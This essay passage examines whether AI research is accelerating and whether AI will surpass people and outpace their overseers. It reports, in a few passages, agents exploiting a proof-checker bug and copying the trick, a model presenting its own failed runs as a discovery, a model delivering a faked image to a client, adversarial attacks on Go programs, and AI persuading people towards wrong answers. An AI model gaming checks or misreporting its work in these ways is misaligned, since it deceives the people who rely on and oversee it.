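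Extra attempts help most when something can check the answers. If a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, a hundred independent attempts give it a 63% chance of solving it at least once, and a thousand make success almost certain. But the model still needs a way to tell the correct answers from the wrong ones. And if its chance on each attempt is one in a billion, a thousand more attempts make no practical difference.

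Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether these methods had changed the pace of progress. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures of ability and compared how well each predicted later results. On three measures, a pair of straight lines described the results best, one for older models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep accelerating also did well, so the researchers couldn't tell from the data whether the speed-up would continue.

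The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models for these conditions, but it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared. The other three measures lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, so other abilities may not have sped up.

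Part of the gain may also be impossible to repeat. A developer that raises reinforcement learning from 1% of its training budget to 50% increases it fiftyfold, on top of any growth in the budget. After that, reinforcement learning can grow little faster than the budget. Genewein and colleagues report that the stages of training after text prediction have begun to use as much computing power as text prediction, or more. Much of this increase has therefore probably already happened. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, describes a possible slowdown in which the length of tasks AI can complete returns from doubling every 3.5 months to doubling every seven months by the end of that year.

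*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented new tests from METR, including longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

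Benchmarks may also overstate what models can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the task lengths implied by benchmark trends with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is unsurprising because real tasks are messier than test problems, but one this large makes benchmark trends a risky basis for predicting when AI will be able to run a research project.

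### Recursive improvement

Recursive improvement is AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. Hutter repeats an old argument that this could lead to infinite progress in a few years. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research, and then AI researchers, who think faster as computers get faster, replace them. Their first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would be complete after four years.

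This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, which has not been true of computer chips. A simple growth equation allows for research getting harder:

growth rate of A = c × A^(s − d)

Here A is the level of AI technology and c is a constant. The exponent s measures how much research increases as AI improves. If s is 1, doubling A doubles the amount of research done in a year, and if s is 0, better AI adds nothing. The exponent d measures how quickly research gets harder. If d is 1, each doubling of A takes twice as much research as the one before.

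Progress speeds up if s is greater than d, continues at a constant percentage rate if they are equal, and slows if s is smaller. If the first doubling takes one year, the consequences are as follows.

| s − d | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 2 years |
| 0.2 | 10 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 14 months | 20 years |
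| −1 | 24 months | 1,023 years |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement. They could take two years or a thousand years, depending on the difference between two numbers that nobody has measured for AI research.

The history of chips gives a rough idea of d. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. There were about twenty doublings over that period, which gives a d of about 0.2. If AI research is similar, progress would speed up as long as s was above 0.2, which doesn't seem like a high threshold.

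But s could be small even for brilliant AI researchers, because research needs experiments as well as ideas, and AI experiments use the same scarce chips that the AI researchers run on. Faster thinking also doesn't shorten the wait for results, so s may fall as AI improves.

An improving system also needs a way to test whether a change was an improvement. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to warn the organisers. An automated research programme that relied on a checker with such a bug could report rapid progress while producing almost no new knowledge.

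### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not justified their assumptions about growth. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he examines the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. That would require growth to keep accelerating for a long time. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence.

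A defender can point out that growth has accelerated before. Hutter quotes the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. This history makes another acceleration less extraordinary, but it doesn't make an explosion likely, since on Hanson's account each acceleration led to a new steady growth rate.

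Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find, citing the same evidence from Moore's law. Genewein and colleagues accept the evidence but reply that training more human researchers is slow and expensive. A company could run 18 times as many copies of an AI researcher within weeks by installing more hardware, or within hours by diverting hardware from other work. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the same budget would pay for all of them in a little over a year. They find it hard to believe that millions of AI researchers would make a negligible difference.

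That reply does less to answer Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. If an improvement depends on several things, the slowest will eventually set the pace, and extra researchers can't get a chip factory built in a week. Genewein and colleagues largely agree with him. They expect physical work and large experiments to dampen recursive improvement, and they note that frictions usually turn accelerating growth into an S-shaped curve long before it becomes infinite. Thorstad adds that limited resources and the laws of physics must eventually end the growth, although the physical limits on computation are very far above the human brain.

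Thorstad's remaining objection is that exponential growth in hardware has often produced only linear growth in performance, for example in chess ratings. But the chess rating scale is logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to a fixed opponent's by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in that ratio. Weather forecasting supports Thorstad better, because chaos keeps the gains from better measurement small.

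Defenders often assume what Thorstad wants them to prove. David Chalmers, whose 2010 paper is one of Thorstad's main targets, assumed that greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In the growth equation, this roughly means that s − d is at least zero. Thorstad is right that nobody has established this. However, Step 2 requires far less than a singularity. Even five doublings followed by a long plateau could leave human overseers far behind.

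### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Early experiments gave little sign that AI was speeding up research. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI tools. METR (2026) thought that AI was probably helping more by early 2026, but its follow-up gave only very weak evidence of how much. METR had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who used several AI agents at once.

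Growth in the amount of code researchers produce can overstate growth in their research output. In July, METR (2026) considered researchers who used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code. In a standard economic model, their total research output rises by a factor of only 2.8, because AI doesn't speed up the other half of their work. If AI helps less with important code than with unimportant code, the factor is between 2.3 and 2.7, and it would be lower still if AI's code were unnecessarily long.

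METR's staff had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed employees about fifteen times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

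The main calculation used Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. One possible explanation for this lower figure is that the index had scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was.

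Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

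The assessment also raised doubts about what Anthropic had told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's August risk report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version called an overall factor of 2 plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought these models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

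Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it. The company said the same in an amended securities filing on 10 November, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current models.

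Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the share of research done by AI as one of three measures that would let the public follow progress inside AI companies. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026), up from below 1% in February (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

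"Leads" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the measured work, but it did none of it entirely on its own. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude models rated the degree of automation. Because Claude models took part in the work, described it and graded it, any shared tendency to overrate Claude's contribution would inflate the figures.

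If AI did 26% of research work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The remaining work may also include the hardest parts to automate, such as choosing which questions to study, so even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't mean research is 26% of the way to full automation.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But one doubling in the pace of progress at one company doesn't show that s is greater than d, so the acceleration may not compound. A single large gain from better tools would produce the same doubling and then level off. If the acceleration does compound,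 the next doubling should take less time than this one did.

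## Where machines exceed people and where they do not

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Step 3 of the argument against oversight is the broader claim that AI will exceed people in every domain. By late 2026, AI had passed the best humans in some domains but was still behind an ordinary adult in others.

### Which humans?

A machine can exceed a typical person without exceeding an expert, the world's best individual, a team, or people who use tools. For instance, driverless cars that crash less often than the average driver aren't necessarily safer than a careful professional, because the average includes drunk and drowsy drivers.

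Comparing machines with people is complicated because no person is an expert at more than a few things. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a system that only matched human experts, but did so across a broad set of tasks, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. It would be far more capable overall than any individual, even though it would not outperform specialists at their own jobs.

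People also tend to change the standard once a machine meets it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives the example of chess, which people regarded as a pinnacle of human intellect until computers mastered it. Deciding which people to compare the machine with before looking at its score helps avoid this.

### Games

Board games are the clearest case of machines beating everyone. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, four games to one. In 2017 a later version beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0, and beat a team of five leading professionals the same week. In chess, a person using a program easily beats a person without one, but probably plays little better than the program would alone.

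These programs specialise in one game, but general-purpose models are catching up. *Slay the Spire* is a single-player strategy game in which the player builds a deck of cards while fighting a series of monsters. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty.

Even superhuman programs can have serious weaknesses. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat it. It mainly won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring, which KataGo rated as safe until it was too late to save.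 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 out of 15 games without a computer's help.

Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained programs on positions that contained the trick, trained a program against a succession of new attackers, and replaced the usual type of neural network with a different one. Some of the defences worked against the original attack, but newly trained attackers won most of their games against each defence.

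KataGo is therefore superhuman against opponents who play normally, but an opponent who has studied its mistakes can beat it. The comparison with a human champion isn't quite fair, because nobody can copy a champion and play millions of practice games against the copy. Someone who could might find strange weaknesses in the champion too. But AI companies sell access to identical copies of their systems, so attackers do have this advantage against AI.

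### Mathematics and programming contests

At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026, systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, scored 100%, according to the news agency AFP. Seven of the 666 human contestants did too. The contestants are among the world's best school students, so a perfect score shows that a machine can match the best of them, but not how far above them it might be.

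Research problems are a better test because the machine is compared with everyone who has tried to solve them. Besides the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids under an outside force, can break down in a finite time. They also list a computer-checkable proof of a conjecture about when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds two open problems in the physics of black holes. It also reports that the model took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. A human-led project to do the same began in 2024 with five years of funding.

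AI now works faster than any individual mathematician and has solved open problems in more fields than any living one. But the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October contained solutions or progress on fewer than a tenth of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model, and a specialist may still be better at a particular problem. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, and there is no agreed way to measure how well they do that.

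At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, the leading programming contest for university students, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. Each human team has three members who share one computer for five hours. Contest problems are unusual because they come with a complete description of what the program must do, and a judge's computer tests the answer, whereas a client who wants a web shop rarely provides a complete description or an automatic test.

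### Paid work

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to test AI on freelance jobs that real clients paid for, such as architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. That is an average of at least 25 hours and $580 per project. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

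The best AI agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the score of its own Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The number of projects on which AI matched or beat the professional therefore rose from six to about 99 in 13 months.

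The gains up to July came both from better models and from the resources they were given. The Center for AI Safety gave each model more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was usually $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, both far less than the professionals charged on average.

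A model's success rate did not fall on jobs that had taken a human longer. In July, models could finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they couldn't do some jobs that a skilled professional can do quickly, such as writing down the notes of a piece of music or testing a real-time game by playing it. Some failures were also hard to spot. One client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator, along with a misshapen 3D model with no surface textures.

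Although a human designer would rarely send a client a fake, a score of 41.3% is closer to human performance than it sounds, because a second professional wouldn't score 100% either. Two equally good designers doing the same job would each win half the time if the judges never declared a tie. The professionals in the index are also a demanding comparison group, because they had already satisfied a paying client.

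Epoch AI ran a similar test in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). It gave models its staff's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so severely that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

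The test had only 11 tasks, and the researchers had removed another, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt. Dropping tasks that AI has mastered makes AI look less useful than it is. But the result hasn't changed much with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others, and found that none met the employee standard.

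Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, comes to a more favourable conclusion. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) says that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition. He says it still falls well behind people in important areas, but that these gaps no longer come from simple errors and are harder to describe. His definition deliberately excludes the physical world and dealing with other people, which together make up a large part of most jobs.

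### Medical screening

The best evidence on AI in breast cancer screening comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in much of Europe. In the other, an AI program estimated the risk of cancer from each mammogram, and that estimate determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The radiologists could also see what the program had marked as suspicious.

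Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, without producing more false alarms. Women in the AI group had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, though a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. In interim results, AI had cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

This trial compared radiologists who had an AI tool with radiologists who didn't. It gives strong evidence that AI helps radiologists, but no direct evidence that AI would do better without them. The AI may have made mistakes that radiologists tend to catch. A trial in which AI read the images alone could settle the question, but a screening programme would need good reason to expect such a trial to be safe before running it.

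### Driving

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs taxis without a driver in several American cities. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group funded by insurers. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had 64 crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to the police. Human drivers in the same places had about three times as many such crashes per mile.

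That is a 68% reduction, and for crashes with injuries the reduction was 81%. The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. According to the study's abstract in *Rise of the machines*, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than people did.

Comparing crash reports is difficult because companies have to report minor scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged only 22% serious enough to count. Other researchers might have counted more or fewer, but a small change wouldn't remove a gap this large. Waymo's own figures are similar and cover many more miles. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026)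 reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles, a distance given by the company.

Deaths are too rare for a similar comparison. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so 271 million miles of ordinary driving would lead to only about three.

Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver in the cities where they operate. Nobody has shown that they are safer than the best drivers, or that they could drive everywhere people do. IIHS notes that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions. Fortune reported that California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Even a poor human driver would usually know not to pass them. Waymo says no one was hurt.

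### Robots and manual skill

Machines can have superhuman physical skill when the task is narrow enough. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported in Nature that their drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. But an ordinary adult has a much wider range of physical skills than a racing drone, and can clear a table, fold a shirt, find the right key and open a stiff door in a house she has never visited.

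Robots were improving quickly at such tasks in late 2026. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, examined five sets of tasks that the company had tracked since January 2025. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, and then to 43% in the next three months. Systems made no measurable progress on precision tasks during that year, then improved sharply. The two highest-ranked systems were language models, ahead of all the systems designed specifically to control robots.

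Playground's ranking compares robots with other robots, so a machine could come first and still be much worse than a person. The robots are slow, and most of the tasks that use real robots remain unsolved. A robot that dropped one plate in five would also meet the 80% standard, but a waiter who did so would be fired. Playground calculates that if the pace since September continued, the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one leading test within a year, in minutes and for about $12 each. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, especially if most of the progress came from a few new models.

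For now, manual skill is the clearest exception to the claim that AI will exceed people in every domain. People are working hard to remove this exception, and recent results show no sign of a barrier.

### Learning on the job

A good employee is much more useful after six months than on her first day. Most AI models don't learn on the job like this, because their parameters stay fixed after release. They can take in a great deal of information during a task, but the next task starts from the same parameters. Developers partly make up for this by letting models keep notes.

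Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times, then attempts it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. It may keep only the notes and code it wrote during practice. The test therefore separates learning a general skill from remembering what worked in one room.

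In office work, models seem to be worse than people at picking up unwritten standards. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphics and asked for a new one in the same style. It produced a chart cluttered with far too much information, while an Epoch designer made a clean and simple one. The designer had the advantage of having worked at Epoch, but that advantage comes from learning on the job.

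AI may eventually turn this weakness into a strength, since copies of a system can pool what they learn. People also quickly forget skills and facts, which *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* counts among the weaknesses we overlook when we take ourselves as the standard.

### Everyday facts

Language models can answer more factual questions than any person, across subjects as different as medieval law, organic chemistry and Brazilian football. They are less reliable on practical facts that vary by place and change over time.

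Before the American elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics. NPR reported that 14% of the answers given in October were wrong or out of date, with error rates of one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the website.

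A typical voter answering from memory might well do worse than the chatbots. The more relevant comparison is with a county election official, who knows the local rules and can look up the rest. An official who gave one voter in seven a wrong answer would be very bad at the job. AI covers more subjects than any human but is less reliable than an ordinary clerk on election rules, so whether it is "better at facts" depends on the question.

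### Forecasting

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams and use simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that much of the error in these tasks is unavoidable and that people already perform close to the limit.

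A common measure of forecasting, the Brier score, shows what this means. If someone gives an event a probability of f, the score is (f − 1)² if the event happens and f² if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the true chance is p, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is error the forecaster can't avoid, and the second is the penalty for giving the wrong probability. Suppose an election candidate has an 80% chance of winning. A perfect forecaster says 80% and gets an average score of 0.16, while one who says 70% gets 0.17, so correcting a ten-point error improves the score by only 0.01.

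But the unavoidable error depends on what the forecaster can find out. If a careful reader of local newspapers could work out that the candidate's chance is really 95%, that reader's unavoidable error would be less than 0.05. An AI system that reads everything might find such evidence more often than people do. Narayanan and Kapoor must therefore also assume that skilled human teams miss little of the useful evidence available.

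The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares forecasting ability by putting the same questions to language models, members of the public and superforecasters. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. In an October 2025 update, the superforecasters' combined forecast scored 0.081 after an adjustment for question difficulty. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, which was better than the public. By extending the trend in a straight line, the institute estimated that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

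Tournaments in 2025 had similar results. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters clearly beat a team of the best AI programs in the second quarter. That summer, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in a Metaculus competition with more than 500 entrants. AI could therefore already outperform most hobby forecasters, but not a skilled team.

To refute the prediction, models would have to beat skilled human teams by a clear margin on geopolitical questions, because Narayanan and Kapoor said "meaningfully outperform". Matching the superforecasters wouldn't be enough. ForecastBench also includes questions on subjects such as share prices and temperatures, which a computer can answer by extrapolating from past data. And people with tools can improve as the models do, since a superforecaster may use the same AI models that she is competing against.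 The 2025 results support the prediction, but they show a gap that was closing steadily rather than a limit that models had reached.

### Persuasion

The second prediction has held up less well. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), by Philipp Schoenegger, Francesco Salvi and colleagues, reports an online quiz experiment with 1,242 Americans. Quiz-takers chatted with either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who tried to steer them sometimes towards the right answer and sometimes towards a wrong one. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding, and the quiz-takers could earn one for answering correctly.

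| Persuader | People who chose the suggested answer when it was right | People who chose it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 85.1% | 35.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |

The column for wrong answers is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, because people who followed advice to choose a wrong answer acted against their own interests. The AI persuaded more of them than the human persuaders did. But missing a quiz bonus is a small loss, and the human persuaders were ordinary participants with no special training. An experienced salesman or con artist might have done better, and people might be much harder to persuade if their savings were at stake. The experiment shows that a 2024 model could outperform typical people at persuasion when the stakes were low, which is not enough to refute the prediction.

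Political persuasion allows a rough comparison between AI and professional methods. In a study published in Nature in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot about the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had found for campaign advertisements. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was about 10 points. But an advertisement can't answer objections, so a trained campaigner given the same time to talk would be a better comparison.

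Two studies by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues appear to conflict on how much more persuasive AI can become. In the first, published in PNAS, they tested single political messages from 24 language models on more than 25,000 people and found that larger models were only slightly more persuasive than much smaller ones, as we would expect if persuasion had a low ceiling. In the second, published in Science, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed politics with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and a well-chosen instruction increased it by up to 27%.

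The likely explanation is that using a larger model adds little to a short message, while conversation and special training offer gains that the first study didn't test. Models can therefore become more persuasive than the first study suggested. Much of the extra effect came from making more factual claims in the conversation, and the more persuasive methods also made those claims less accurate. A human persuader could also lie more, but couldn't produce so many relevant-sounding claims so quickly.

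A small average effect can hide large effects on a few people. Persuasion also affects oversight more directly than most skills do, because a system that could talk its supervisors into a bad decision could undermine their oversight even if it were no better than them at anything else and worse at tasks like folding shirts.

### When the human is the point

Other activities seem safe from machines because it matters who does them. A surgeon needs the patient's consent before an operation. A computer might predict with 99% accuracy what each patient would say, but its prediction would not be consent, because consent has to come from the patient. Cars have been faster than runners for more than a century, but the Olympic 100 metres is still a race between people. People also still follow the world chess championship, although computers have played better than any person for two decades.

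The every-domain claim covers tasks where a common standard can score both people and machines, so acts such as giving consent are not exceptions to it. A machine is not eligible to give a patient's consent, whatever its abilities, just as her brother is not, however well he knows her.

A defender of the claim could misuse this answer to dismiss any domain where people stay ahead. If patients kept preferring human nurses, for example, he could say that they simply wanted a human. One way to prevent this is to ask whether the judgement would change if the judges didn't know who had done the work. A patient can tell whether an injection hurt without knowing who gave it, so machines can be better or worse than people at giving injections. But if a dying man is comforted by having another person beside him, and would feel cheated to learn that it was a machine, then part of what he values is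 that his companion is human, which no improvement in a machine's performance could supply.

In many activities, machines can exceed people in some respects but not in others. A witness in court should be accurate, and a camera is often more accurate than a person. But a survivor who describes a massacre also tells others what it was like to be there, and can answer for what she says. A machine could produce a more complete account of the same events without bearing witness in this sense.

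Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the word "superhuman" on similar grounds. Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, describes asking the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio why he used it for machines that lack consciousness, empathy and moral intelligence. She argues that solving problems faster than people doesn't make something more than human. She thinks the word devalues human agency and hides what we care about in being human. She agrees with Bengio that powerful and unreliable AI systems are dangerous in critical infrastructure and need much better governance, but says people can make that case without calling the systems superhuman.

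Vallor is right that a higher score on a task doesn't make a machine a higher kind of being, and "better than people at this task" would usually be clearer than "superhuman". But this is an objection to a word, and the claim that AI will exceed human intelligence in every domain can be made without that word. She also writes that the most ordinary human does vastly more than the most powerful AI system. That was easier to defend in 2024, before AI could do two-fifths of a varied set of freelance projects at a professional level, though it is still true of much that people do with their hands and with each other.

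Some roles require a human by their nature, but that does little to protect overseers from being outpaced. For example, only the patient can consent to an operation, but that doesn't help her judge whether the surgeon's plan is sound.

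## Why overseers might fall behind

Step 4 of the argument against oversight is that overseers have to understand, or keep up with, what they oversee. Oversight requires observing, judging and correcting, and all three have to work. A hospital pharmacist, for example, sees each prescription before the patient gets the drug, judges whether the dose is safe, and can refuse to supply the drug if it isn't. If nurses take drugs from a cupboard she never sees, she can't judge the doses, and if she spots an error after the injection, it is too late to withhold the drug.

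A system can outpace its overseers because its work is too hard to understand, too fast to interrupt or too plentiful to review. Difficulty mostly makes the work harder to judge, speed mostly makes it harder to correct, and volume mostly makes it harder to observe, since nobody looks at most of it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which is also making their work harder to observe.

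Overseers might fall behind because a system's work is too difficult for them to check, which requires the system to be more able than they are in some way. They might also fall behind because there is too much work to check, and this doesn't require a more able system. Even a photocopier can produce more pages than anyone can read.

### Too hard to judge

For some years after computers overtook people at chess, people could still help them. In 2005 an online tournament let humans and programs enter in any combination. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, later wrote that teams of people and programs dominated even the strongest programs playing alone. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who ran several ordinary computers at once and were good at deciding which program to trust in each position.

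People working with chess programs could once add something because the programs had known weaknesses. For example, they often misjudged blocked positions, where a plan could take more moves to work than the program could look ahead. Later programs lost most of these weaknesses. In correspondence chess, players can consult programs for days before each move, and nearly all games between the leading players now end in draws. A person who overrules a top program today is usually making a mistake.

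As an AI system improves, a human reviewer whose skill stays the same can start to add more errors than she fixes. Suppose she corrects 60% of the system's wrong answers but also changes 4% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the AI gets 800 of 1,000 cases right, she fixes 120 errors and adds 32, so the total falls from 200 to 112. If a better AI gets 950 right, she fixes 30 errors and adds 38, so the total rises from 50 to 58. At these rates, her review increases the number of errors once the AI's error rate is below 6.25%.

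Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found a similar pattern outside chess. Their 2024 meta-analysis in Nature Human Behaviour covered 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations.

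Whether combining people with AI helped depended on which was better at the task alone. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People who are better than the AI at a task also seem to be better at knowing when to trust it. Most of the experiments involved choosing between options. Combinations looked more promising in the few that involved creating something, such as a text or an image.

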